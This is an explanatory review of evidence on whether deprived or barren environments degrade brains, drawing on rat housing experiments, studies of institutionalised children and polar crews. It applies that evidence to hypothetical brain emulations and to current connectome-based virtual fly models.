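An enriched rat's cortex might be 5% heavier than its isolated brother's because the large cage added tissue, or because the bare cage removed some. If an empty box only fails to add connections, an emulated mouse that spends a month in it stays about as it was on the day of the scan, but if the box removes connections, the mouse comes out worse than it went in. Experiments with a third group of rats suggest that enrichment and isolation both contribute to the gap, in proportions that depend on the rat's age and the part of the cortex. They do not show that a bare cage destroys connections a rat already had, although rats that lose an enriched cage behave differently from rats that never had one.

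### Three brothers in three cages

Diamond and colleagues divided the gap by taking three brothers from each litter and putting one in each kind of housing. If *E*, *S* and *I* stand for the thickness of the cortex in the enriched, standard colony and impoverished brothers, then

E − I = (E − S) + (S − I)

where *E − S* is what the enriched cage adds to ordinary housing and *S − I* is what isolation costs. The researchers did this with 22 litters from 25 to 55 days of age and 21 litters from 60 to 90 days. The table shows which kind of housing accounted for most of the gap in three strips of cortex, running from the top of the brain down the side.

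| Strip of cortex | 25–55 days | 60–90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Both about equally | Both, with enrichment stronger towards the back |
| Upper side | Mainly isolation | Enrichment at the back, isolation further forward |
| Side | Isolation | Mainly isolation |

In newly weaned rats, isolation accounted for about half or more of the gap. In young adults, enrichment had the larger effect on both the weight and thickness of the occipital cortex. The results for the somesthetic cortex are less clear, because isolation appeared to have the larger effect on its thickness in young adults but not on its weight.

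Diamond and colleagues suggest that isolation thinned the side of the cortex, which includes the area that processes sound, because the isolated rats lived in a quiet room and rats rely heavily on hearing. That is plausible, but these rats also had no company, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of quiet from the effect of being alone. A programmer could easily leave sound out of an empty virtual box, which would make it even quieter than the rats' room.

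The split between enrichment and isolation is rough. The whole gap in thickness was only about 2 to 6%, so each part is smaller still, and about 20 litters at each age is a small sample for measuring a difference of 1 or 2%.

An isolated rat can end up with a thinner cortex than its brother even if its own cortex never shrank. For example, both cortices might be 100 units thick at weaning, then grow to 104 in a standard cage but only 102 in isolation. Diamond and colleagues write of a "decrease" at the side of the cortex, but they measured each rat once, after death. To show that isolation removes tissue, they would have needed a fourth brother, killed on the day the others entered their cages.

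A copy of an emulation's complete state, saved on the first day, could take the fourth brother's place. After a month, the experimenter could compare the emulation with this copy and list every connection it had lost, though some would have been lost in any environment.

Isolation may hold back growth in a newly weaned rat, but the emulated mouse is an adult and has already completed that growth. The older rats in the experiment are therefore the better guide. They had lived three to a cage from weaning until day 60, when the experimenters moved some of them to isolation. Their results suggest that the emulated mouse would mostly miss out on gains in its occipital cortex, but might fall behind an ordinarily housed copy in the areas at the side. This is uncertain because a rat has only just reached adulthood at 60 days.

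### Whether the standard cage is normal

Splitting the gap this way treats the standard colony rat as normal. If the enriched cage is closer to normal, as Neal and colleagues suggest, then *E − S* is partly the repair of a deficit.

The largest body of evidence for this concerns illness and death. Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, combined 214 studies of 6,495 mice and rats. They left out studies in which the conventionally housed animals lived alone and the enriched ones lived in groups, so a difference in company cannot explain their results. Most of the studies gave the animals a disease and measured how bad it became. To combine such different measurements, the researchers divided each difference by the typical spread within a group:

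standardised difference = (average severity in conventional cages − average severity in enriched cages) / standard deviation

Conventionally housed animals were sicker than enriched animals by an average of 0.74 standard deviations. The difference was 0.71 for cancer, 0.72 for cardiovascular disease, 0.87 for stroke, 0.91 for signs of anxiety and 1.24 for signs of depression. If severity follows a bell curve, the overall average means that about 77% of the conventionally housed animals were sicker than the average enriched animal, compared with 50% if housing had no effect. The conventionally housed animals were also 48% more likely to die at any given time, and their median survival was about 9% shorter. The result was similar in animals that had not been given a disease.

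Only 35% of the studies reported that the people measuring the outcomes did not know which cage an animal came from, and many counted animals that shared a cage as independent cases. Cait and colleagues answer that even the largest estimate of the bias from unblinded measurement is 0.19, which would still leave an effect of about 0.55. They also removed nine small studies with implausibly large effects before looking for causes, and reran the analysis without the weights that shared cages distort, but the effect remained each time.

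They conclude that conventional housing is better regarded as a deprivation treatment than as a normal baseline. The health evidence supports that, but it is weaker evidence about brains than it might seem. In 78 of the 160 disease comparisons they sorted by type of enrichment, a running wheel was the only enrichment. Much of the evidence therefore shows that rodents get sicker if they cannot exercise, which could be true without any change in their brain wiring. The type of enrichment made no significant difference to the results, but two-thirds of the studies did not describe their conventional cages properly, so the analysis could easily have missed a difference. An emulation with no tumours or arteries could not develop several of these illnesses.

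*Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* also argues that researchers should not assume an animal's responses in an ordinary cage are normal without evidence. The standard for an ordinary cage has also changed. According to *Bored at home?*, a cardboard tube counted as enrichment 25 years ago and now just meets the basic recommendations for laboratory housing. A "standard" mouse scanned today might therefore have grown up in a cage that an older paper would have called enriched.

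Life in the wild is the obvious alternative baseline, and even the enriched cage is poor by comparison. Cait and colleagues note that wild mice and rats living in fields range over dozens to hundreds of square metres, while ten or more rats shared about half a square metre in the Berkeley enriched cage. The rats in the outdoor pen had a heavier cortex, which fits the idea that the enriched cage goes only part of the way towards normal.

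Comparing laboratory animals directly with wild ones is harder. *Effect of Environmental Enrichment on the Brain and on Learning and Cognition* (Zentall, 2021) cites Darwin, who attributed the difference in brain size between wild and domestic rabbits to the wild rabbits' richer surroundings. But people have bred domestic rabbits for many generations, so the difference could be inherited. The outdoor pen avoids this problem because its rats came from laboratory stock.

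In *A Developmental Theory of Environmental Enrichment* (1977), Cummins and colleagues reported that differences between enriched and deprived rats are most apparent in animals with light brains. They proposed that some neurons need stimulation to develop, and that their development is delayed in isolated rats. If enrichment pushed brains beyond their normal size, one would expect heavy brains to gain as well.

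This inference is reasonable, but the pattern can also arise by chance. Isolated rats chosen for having the lightest brains will tend to differ most from their brothers, whatever the cause. The theory also explains results from young rats better than those from old ones. Rats that first entered enriched cages at 766 days of age still developed a thicker cortex, which is hard to explain as catching up on growth missed in childhood.

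How we judge the same emulated mouse brain depends on what we compare it with. If its wiring stayed the same for a month in the empty box, the mouse would have lost nothing since the scan, but it might have been underdeveloped from the start compared with a wild mouse. The housing experiments cannot settle which comparison matters for harm, because that is a philosophical question.

### What animals from bare cages can and cannot do

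Most of the evidence suggests that animals from bare cages learn, but make more mistakes on the way. This is milder than brain damage, which one would expect to leave them unable to do some things however much they practised.

Some of the differences are clear. Zentall describes an experiment by Hullinger and colleagues in which rats that had spent a month in enriched housing remembered the position of a hidden platform in a pool better than ordinarily housed rats, and explored an unfamiliar object more. In the experiment by Neal and colleagues, rats had to burrow under a partition to escape the smell of a cat. The enriched rats did this sooner than isolated rats and rats kept in a group without objects, though each group had only eight rats.

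Zentall cites work by Dell and Rose in which enriched and isolated rats made about the same number of initial errors in a maze, but the isolated rats repeated their errors more often. So they were slower to stop taking a path that had already failed. This fits well with Rosenzweig and Bennett's finding that impoverished rats tend to catch up over a series of trials, because rats that are slow to correct their errors can still correct them eventually.

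Zentall's own laboratory found a similar effect in pigeons. The birds chose between an option that delivered food on 75% of trials and one that delivered it on 50% but signalled in advance whether food was coming. Pigeons from ordinary cages soon came to prefer the worse option. Pigeons that spent four hours after each session in a large cage with three other birds, perches, sand and water chose the better option for many sessions before they too switched to the worse one.

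Enriched animals also do worse in some respects. When experimenters rotate a maze that the rats have learned, enriched rats are more disrupted than isolated ones, apparently because they had been navigating by landmarks outside the maze. This is a sensible strategy in most real places, where landmarks rarely move. The two groups solve the maze differently, and a single score for "learning ability" would hide that difference.

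Motivation complicates nearly all of these tests. Housing affects spatial learning more in rats that have gone 24 to 36 hours without food than in rats that have gone 12 to 14. Isolated rats also find some levels of electric shock more unpleasant than enriched rats do. A rat that is less hungry or more frightened may perform badly in a maze it has learned well. On some tasks, housing makes no clear difference. For example, mice in different kinds of housing learned to blink at a signal about equally well.

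The size of the effect on learning in healthy animals is hard to estimate. Cait and colleagues give a very large standardised difference of 1.41 for the hidden-platform test, based on 12 studies, but all the animals had had experimental strokes. Housing had a much smaller effect (0.39) on the size of the damaged area, perhaps because both groups often spent the first day after the stroke, when most of the damage occurs, in the same bare cages. The figures suggest that surroundings matter a great deal to an injured brain, but they should not be used to estimate the effect on an uninjured one.

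These results suggest a test for the emulated mouse. After the mouse's month in the empty box, an experimenter could run it through the same series of mazes many times and compare it with a copy from a richer world. If it started badly but caught up, it had probably missed some experience. A gap that remained after long practice would be much better evidence of damage.

### Moving animals between cages

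Experiments that move animals from one kind of housing to another test more directly whether the effects last. Moves from poorer to richer housing have given encouraging results. *Environmental influence on brain and behavior of year-old rats* (Riege, 1971) reports positive effects in rats first enriched at 300 days of age. Kempermann's 18-month-old mice also had more new neurons after enrichment. Neither result suggests that animals can benefit from enrichment only if they receive it early in life.

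The old mice, and the old rats in Diamond's experiment, came from ordinary shared cages, so their recovery shows that late enrichment can improve an ordinarily housed animal's brain. These experiments did not test whether enrichment can fully restore an animal after months alone, which is the hardest case. Children who leave institutions for families are a closer parallel to that case.

The gains seem to fade in part when enrichment ends. Martin, Negredo and Avendaño (2021), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in early stations of sensory processing in mature brains*, studied brainstem neurons that relay touch signals from a rat's whiskers. Adult rats spent three hours a day, five days a week, in an enriched cage for two months. Five of them then went back to standard housing full time for another two months. The table gives the averages per neuron.

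| Measure | Side of brain | Standard | Enriched | Enriched, then standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch points | Left | 18.1 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| Branch points | Right | 14.6 | 20.4 | 17.7 |
| Dendrite length (micrometres) | Left | 1,237 | 1,114 | 1,538 |
| Dendrite length (micrometres) | Right | 780 | 1,169 | 1,137 |

Enrichment increased the number of branch points by 37% on the left and 40% on the right. Two months later, roughly a third of that gain remained on the left and half on the right. The extra length on the right hardly changed. No average fell below that of the rats that had never left standard cages, so these neurons lost some of their gains but showed no sign of damage.

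The samples are too small to support more than this. The last column is based on 12 neurons per side, and the researchers treated each neuron as a separate case although several came from the same rat. The rats in that column were also two months older than the others, and age alone can change dendrites. On the left side, dendrites were longest in the rats that had gone back to standard cages, which a simple account of gain and loss does not predict.

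Smith, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral and physiological consequences of enrichment loss in rats*, set out to model loss in people, such as losing a relationship or a home. They gave rats long-term access to a rich environment and then took it away, rather than doing something unpleasant to them. Smith and colleagues report that the rats overate, showed signs of helplessness and had an abnormal stress-hormone system, a combination they compare to depression.

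The comparison groups make this result important. *Loss of Environmental Enrichment Elicits Behavioral and Physiological Dysregulation in Female Rats* (Morano, Hoskins and colleagues, 2019) explains that the male rats that had lost enrichment differed both from rats that still had it and from rats that had always lived in ordinary cages, alone or in pairs. Antidepressants reversed most of the effects. Female rats that lost enrichment likewise spent more time immobile when put in water they could not escape, and ate more during the day.

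A rat that floats in the water may have given up, or it may be saving energy. Later papers from the same laboratory use the more neutral term "passive coping". The weight gain and hormone changes are also evidence that loss has a real effect, and they do not depend on how floating is interpreted.

Smail, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular neurobiology of loss*, looked for the cause in the basolateral amygdala. They kept male rats for four weeks in groups of ten, in a one-cubic-metre cage with toys that changed weekly, then moved some to bare cages on their own. In these rats, a mesh of molecules called the extracellular matrix became denser around certain inhibitory neurons. A dense mesh is thought to make these neurons' connections harder to change. When the researchers injected an enzyme at the start of the bare-cage period to break down the mesh, the rats did not develop the behaviour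 typical of loss.

Gene activity also differed from that of rats in standard housing, and Smail and colleagues conclude that removing enrichment is "not merely a return" to the standard condition. The isolated rats had lost their companions as well as their toys, but the laboratory's earlier experiments suggest that losing company alone does not produce the effect. All of this work comes from one laboratory, and the main behavioural tests were done about a week after the move. It shows that losing enrichment can leave rats worse off for a time than rats in standard housing, but not whether they recover on their own after a few months.

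An emulation's earlier experience therefore matters as much as its current environment. A mouse scanned from a standard colony cage has relatively little to lose. A mouse moved to an empty virtual world after months in a rich one would be more like the rats in Cincinnati, and so would an emulation of a person who had lived an ordinary human life. A model that left out the extracellular matrix might not reproduce this effect of loss at all, even if its neurons and synapses were accurate.

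### Captive elephants and whales

The same uncertainties affect a 2021 argument by the neuroscientist Bob Jacobs and colleagues that captivity damages the brains of elephants and of cetaceans such as whales and dolphins. The main objection is that the researchers extrapolate from rodents.

The objection has some merit, because even in rodents the thinner cortex may reflect missed growth rather than damage. But species differences could also make captivity worse for elephants and whales. They normally travel much further than rats and live much longer, so captivity may deprive them of more, and for decades.

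Whether an elephant was captured in the wild or born in a zoo should matter too. A captured elephant has lost a rich environment, like the rats that the Cincinnati researchers moved to bare cages, while one born in a zoo is more like a rat that went into a small cage at weaning. If captivity harms both, it may do so in different ways. Comparing brains from wild and captive elephants of similar ages would give much stronger evidence about elephants than any experiment on rats.

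## Evidence from deprived children and isolated adults

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to barren rooms for months, so the human evidence comes from people who ended up in deprived settings through circumstance or choice. Brain scans of children who spent their first years in Romanian orphanages show large differences that last into adulthood, though a randomised trial found that foster care corrected some of these differences. Adults who spent a year at polar stations show smaller and less certain changes. An emulation copied from an adult has more in common with a polar crew than with an infant in an orphanage, so the polar studies are more relevant to emulations even though their evidence is weaker.

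Most of these studies use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which measures the size of brain regions in a living person but cannot show individual synapses. A region that looks smaller may have lost connections or may just contain less fluid.

### Romanian children adopted in Britain

When the Ceaușescu regime fell in 1989, many Romanian orphanages were keeping infants in cots without toys, with too little food and hardly any contact with caregivers. The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed children whom British families adopted from these institutions. Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned 67 of them at ages 23 to 28. Most had entered an institution within weeks of birth, and their stays lasted 3 to 41 months. For comparison, the researchers also scanned 21 adults born in Britain who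 had been adopted before they were six months old.

The Romanian adoptees' brains were on average 8.57% smaller than the British adoptees', or 1.13 standard deviations, more than 20 years after the Romanian adoptees had left the institutions. If brain sizes follow a bell curve, about 87% of the Romanian adoptees had a smaller brain than the average British adoptee.

Each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction in brain volume of 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27%. At that rate, a child who left at 36 months would have a brain about 8% smaller than one who left at 6 months. This association is better evidence than the difference between the two groups because it compares Romanian adoptees only with each other, so differences in head size between the two countries are an unlikely explanation.

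Hunger could also explain the smaller brains, since about 69% of the Romanian children were severely underweight when they arrived in Britain. Children who weighed less on arrival showed a weak tendency to have smaller brains as adults (p = 0.06), but adjusting for arrival weight did not remove the effect of length of stay. Mackes and colleagues conclude that the causes were largely psychosocial.

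That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. A result that just misses significance in about 60 people is not evidence that food made no difference, and nobody recorded what the children ate. When the researchers adjusted for adult height, the coefficient linking length of stay to brain volume shrank from −0.31 to −0.20. Missing height data may explain some of that change, but poor growth of the whole body could account for part of the effect. Birth weight and genetic scores for head size were not related to length of stay, so there is no sign that children prone to small brains left later.

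The Romanian adoptees' IQs were about 11 points lower on average, and their parents reported more symptoms of inattention and hyperactivity. In a statistical model, brain volume accounted for about half of the IQ gap and a third of the gap in symptoms. This doesn't prove that the smaller brains caused the problems, since deprivation could have affected both separately. Earlier follow-ups had also found that the children's marked cognitive impairments faded, leaving most within the normal range by adulthood, so much of a person's ability can recover even if their brain stays small.

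One region in the lower part of the right temporal lobe was larger than expected for the brain's size, and adoptees in whom it was larger had fewer attention symptoms. Mackes and colleagues suggest that it may have compensated for some effects of deprivation.

The researchers scanned each person only once, so they cannot tell whether the brains failed to grow or lost tissue later. *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* (Mackes, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) later examined the same cohort. The adoptees had less white matter, the tissue that contains the long connections between brain regions, but its microscopic organisation seemed unaffected. That looks more like missed growth than injury.

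### The Bucharest trial

British families did not choose children at random, and children who stayed in the orphanages longer may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the project's researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide which would go to foster families. They also followed 72 children who had grown up with their own families.

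The researchers did not stop children in the other group from leaving institutions later. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, many had left, and the children in the trial had spent from 4% to 100% of their lives in institutions. The trial therefore mostly compares early removal with later removal, and probably underestimates the effect of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

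The project first scanned the children's brains when they were about nine. *The impact of out-of-home care on brain development* summarises those scans as showing that white matter recovered in children who had moved to foster care, but grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies and synapses) did not. For *Early deprivation alters structural brain development from middle childhood to adolescence*, Sheridan, Mukerji and colleagues (2022) scanned 115 participants at about 16. The table gives their results at that age.

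| Measure at 16 | Children ever in an institution, compared with family-raised children | Foster care group, compared with the group left in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Grey matter volume | Smaller | No clear difference |
| White matter volume | Smaller | No clear difference |
| Deep structures, including the hippocampus | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Thickness of some prefrontal areas | Thicker | Thinner |
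| Condition of white matter tracts | Worse in a few places | Better in a few places |

Foster care produced no detectable recovery in overall brain volume, which was 2.5 to 5.5% lower, depending on the measure, in the children who had ever lived in an institution. Grey matter volume differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between the two halves of the trial. But with 41 teenagers in each half, the margin of error is more than 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so a modest recovery could have gone undetected. The recovery in white matter volume reported at age nine is also doubtful, since no significant effect remained at 16. There is better evidence that foster care improved the condition of some white matter tracts, though the affected tracts differed between the two ages.

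Between ages 9 and 16, the prefrontal cortex thinned more in the foster children than in those left in institutions, which brought the foster children closer to children raised by their own families. Enriched rats have a thicker cortex, but the human cortex normally thins during adolescence, probably in part because the brain prunes connections it doesn't need. The comparison over time included only 50 children from the trial, and the two sets of scans came from different machines, so the exact locations are uncertain. Even so, anyone who judged an emulated teenager by the thickness of its cortex, or by how many connections it had kept, could easily mistake normal development for decline.

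Electrical activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), seems to have recovered better than volume. *Timing of Intervention Affects Brain Electrical Activity in Children* reports that before the random assignment, the institutionalised children had more slow activity and less fast activity than family-raised children. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* found that the foster children's activity had become normal by the 12-year follow-up. Their test scores improved too, but *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* notes that they were still behind the family-raised children at about four years old.

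Lurie, Gruhn and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality and Adolescent Cortical Structure*, studied which aspects of foster care helped. Better caregiving in early childhood accounted for part of foster care's effect on the thickness of one frontal area at age 16. An infant needs somebody who responds to it, which a virtual nursery full of toys would not provide.

### Polar stations and spacecraft

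Stahn, Gunga and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Changes in Response to Long Antarctic Expeditions*, studied five men and four women who lived for 14 months at Neumayer III, a German station in Antarctica. The crew was cut off from the outside world for nine of those months, according to the Alfred Wegener Institute's *How extreme environmental conditions affect the human brain*. The researchers scanned eight of the crew before and after the expedition, along with nine matched people who stayed at home.

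The crew's dentate gyrus shrank by 7.2% on average, a larger change than in the people at home. Blood levels of brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a growth factor, had fallen in the crew after the first quarter of the expedition and were still about 45% below their starting level six weeks after it ended. Some areas of the cortex had also lost 3 to 4% of their grey matter.

The shrinkage has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so with a group of eight, the true change could plausibly be anything from almost none to a loss of about 14%. People whose dentate gyrus shrank more also did worse on a test of spatial processing, and the shrinkage accounted for 87% of the variation in scores. Such a close relationship is hard to believe, because neither brain scans nor short cognitive tests are that precise. It would probably be weaker in a larger group.

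A shortage of new neurons cannot explain a change this large. By Spalding's estimate of how fast adults replace neurons in the hippocampus, 14 months without new ones would leave the group of neurons that gets replaced only about 2% smaller than normal. If the 7.2% figure is roughly right, most of the change must come from something else, such as smaller cells, fewer synapses or less fluid.

Roalf, Basner and colleagues ran the larger study, *Transient gray matter decline during antarctic isolation*, at Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau. India Med Today reports that they scanned 25 crew members before a year at the station, straight afterwards and five months later, and compared them with 25 people who had not been isolated. Grey matter had declined in the hippocampus and several other areas but had partly recovered by the last scan, according to *Sensory Deprivation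 and the Brain*, a 2026 review. People who slept better lost less grey matter. The partial recovery fits Stahn's expectation that such changes are reversible, which Science News reported in *Scientists' brains shrank a bit after an extended stay in Antarctica*.

Monotony is only one possible cause of the decline at Concordia. The station stands at 3,230 metres, where the air is thin. *Changes in cerebral vascular reactivity and structure* found that three weeks at 5,050 metres reduced grey matter volume by 2.6% in six volunteers. Sleep can also affect the measurements. In *Plasticity and Susceptibility of Brain Morphometry Alterations to Insufficient Sleep*, measured grey matter fell in 18 of 22 people after 36 hours awake and rose in 20 of the 22 after one night's sleep. They are unlikely to have lost and regrown that much tissue in two days.

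Spaceflight is even harder to interpret. In *Hippocampal Volumetric Changes in Astronauts Following a Mission*, Batool, Jaswal and colleagues (2025) found that 17 astronauts had a smaller hippocampus after six months on the International Space Station. But weightlessness also changes the volume of fluid inside the skull (*Effect of spaceflight experience on human brain structure, microstructure, and function*), which can alter a scan even if isolation has no effect.

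Confinement studies on the ground can avoid the effects of weightlessness, thin air and polar darkness. In the MARS500 project, volunteers spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* reports changes in their white matter near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes. This is probably the least confounded test of long confinement in adults, but it was a single mission with a small crew. Most laboratory confinement studies last less than 60 days, according to *Brains in space*.

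### The missing studies of solitary confinement

None of these adults lived alone. The closest human equivalent of a rat's impoverished cage is solitary confinement, in which prisoners spend 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a cell. *Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system* describes these cells as no larger than 6 by 9 feet and estimates that about 48,000 people were in solitary confinement in the United States in 2021. A tenth of them had been there for three years.

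No published study seems to have scanned prisoners' brains before and after solitary confinement. Researchers have concentrated on mental health and death rates, which *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviews. *The body in isolation* cites a 2018 study in which prisoners who had been in solitary confinement were three times as likely as others to have symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. It also notes that some researchers consider the harms limited or unproven.

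Scanning prisoners only after solitary confinement would provide little evidence of whether it changed their brains, because prisons do not choose people for it at random. People with a mental illness may be more likely to be put there, and their brains may already have been unusual. Research on loneliness has the same problem. *Association between loneliness and hippocampal responses to dynamic social stimuli* cites a study of about 40,000 people in which lonelier people tended to have a smaller hippocampus, but loneliness may not have been the cause.

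### What this means for an emulated adult

The orphanage studies would be a poor guide to how the brain of an emulated healthy 40-year-old would change during a year alone in an empty virtual room. The children were deprived while their brains were growing fastest, and a 40-year-old's brain has finished that growth. In rats too, isolation accounts for more of the brain difference between enriched and impoverished housing in the youngest animals.

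*Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that if the brain has critical periods for care and company, as it does for vision, deprivation outside them may have much less effect. The Romanian studies cannot test this directly, because nearly all the children entered institutions soon after birth, and those who stayed longest were also the oldest when they left. These studies would be much more relevant to an emulated infant, or to any emulation that had to mature in a virtual world, than to an emulated adult.

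The polar studies involve adults, the relevant age group, but the crews had colleagues, work and a building to walk around in. An empty virtual room would be far more monotonous, so its effects could be larger than any seen in Antarctica. However, the crews also faced darkness, danger and, at Concordia, thin air, which an emulation would not experience unless somebody simulated them.

These studies make it credible that a monotonous year can change an adult's brain, and that some of the change reverses within months. But the studies are too small, and their results have too many other possible explanations, to show that monotony removes connections from an adult brain. A better test would confine several larger crews at sea level, with normal light and sleep, and give only half of the crews varied surroundings and plenty to do.

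## Nervous systems already running in virtual worlds

Engineers have connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body, and hobbyists have put a newer fly connectome into video games. None of these simulated flies could show whether a barren virtual world degrades an emulation, because their wiring cannot grow or shrink. Researchers have also connected lab-grown living neurons and artificial learning agents to sparse virtual worlds. Both change with experience, but the experiments did not compare a rich world with a poor one.

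### What a model needs before a housing effect can appear

A month in an empty box can change an emulated mouse only if the model learns over periods that long. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by their "learning horizon", on a scale from no learning through seconds and days to years. Rats' brains took days or weeks to respond to their cages, so a model that adapted only over a few seconds would not reproduce the effect.

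Besides the growth and pruning of connections, their minimal brain emulation needs a complete and accurate connectome, neurons with several compartments, and neuromodulation, in which interacting chemical systems adjust how neurons respond. The researchers scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten features, and none scored highly on all ten. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* has a shorter list of essentials, which includes changes in wiring due to activity, and also reports that no existing model has them all.

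Speed is another obstacle to simulating large brains. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, for only about five minutes of simulated time. The model ran at 1/120th of real speed, so simulating a 30-day month would take 3,600 days, or almost ten years. The researchers also had to guess much of the wiring from a coarse brain scan.

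Even a fast model with realistic plasticity would be hard to check. The largest recordings of neural activity usually last minutes to hours, so researchers would have little whole-brain data to compare with a month of simulated change.

### A fly brain made of threshold neurons

The most complete attempts so far use fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took a connectome with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses and gave every neuron the same simple rule. A neuron adds up the signals it receives, leaks charge until it returns to its resting voltage, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. If *v*ᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i* and *g*ᵢ is the drive it receives from other neurons, the equations are

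dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ each time neuron *j* fires

The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45. The time constants are *T* = 20 milliseconds and *τ* = 5 milliseconds. The weight *w*ⱼᵢ is 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and is negative if *j* is inhibitory. The team adjusted only the 0.275 and took the other values from earlier work.

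The drive fades so quickly that a spike at one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. About 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

These equations never change the weights *w*, so the model could run for a simulated year without gaining or losing a synapse. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the weights belong to the model's rule *F*, while the voltages and drives belong to its state *X*.

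The model also has no activity of its own, since every neuron's baseline firing rate is zero. In a world with nothing to sense, its neurons would stop firing, whereas a living animal's brain stays active in a bare cage. Even when the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 200 times a second, only 455 neurons became active.

The model reproduces brief responses to taste and touch quite well. Activity from the sugar-sensing neurons spreads to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connectome but in only one of 100 in which Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

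The team also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. So did four of the other 95, which the model had not predicted. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting no extension for every type would have been right 87% of the time. The team reports 91% accuracy over 164 predictions, or 84% without this experiment. The lower figure is a fairer measure of the model's ability, and all the predictions concern feeding and grooming.

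### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu now works, released a video of this brain model controlling a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop with four steps:

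1. Events in the virtual world stimulate particular sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The program calculates how the brain model responds over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. It reads the activity of a few output neurons, such as those involved in turning, walking forwards, grooming and feeding, and turns this into simple commands for the body.
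4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The loop runs about 67 times per simulated second. Controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies turn the commands into movements of the simulated fly's 87 joints, so the lifelike gait comes from them and not from the connectome. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body. The engineers used only a few of them and set by hand how strongly each one affects movement.

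The table compares the brain model with the requirements for a minimal brain emulation.

| Feature | Minimal brain emulation | Brain model in Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Complete, with verified synapses | Measured brain connectome |
| Neurons included | Roughly the whole body's | The brain's |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons | Neurons that differ only in their connections and whether they excite or inhibit |
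| Structure of each neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
| Plasticity | Growth and pruning of connections | Largely missing |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | Largely missing |

Eon acknowledges that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing" from its virtual fly, so the fly's wiring would not decline if the company left it in an empty arena for a month. This doesn't show that an accurate emulation of a fly would be equally safe. Living flies do seem to respond to their surroundings. Gerhard Technau reported in 1984 that the number of nerve fibres in the mushroom bodies, which flies need for learning about smells, depended on experience as well as age and sex. An emulated fly with plasticity should show the same effect, so checking for it would be a good first test of whether virtual housing matters.

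Eon does not appear to have released a later version that learns. Троицкий вариант's *Муха на экране*, a Russian account of the project, found no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by autumn 2026. The company hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly. Whether such a mouse could degrade in an empty box would depend on whether engineers added the plasticity missing from the fly.

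### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a realistic walk can be misleading. In their preprint, *The digital sphinx*, they connected a virtual fly body to a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They put an artificial network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, and trained this added network by trial and reward to reproduce a real fly's movements.

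The sphinx walked with realistic joint movements and coordination between its six legs. Троицкий вариант points out that a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The trained network can evidently produce realistic movements from the wrong animal's brain, so realistic behaviour is weak evidence that a model works like the animal it is meant to copy.

Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome. One reviewer asked them to test this and to try a shuffled connectome. Another noted that worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits might have helped. That objection is reasonable, and a random network would be the best way to test it. But even if the worm's rhythms helped, the sphinx would not be an emulation of a fly.

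It is less clear how far the criticism applies to Eon. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used trial-and-reward training to connect the parts of its fly, but Eon's own post describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. If Eon's description is right, its fly is more constrained than the sphinx, because experiments on real flies had already linked the chosen output neurons to particular behaviours.

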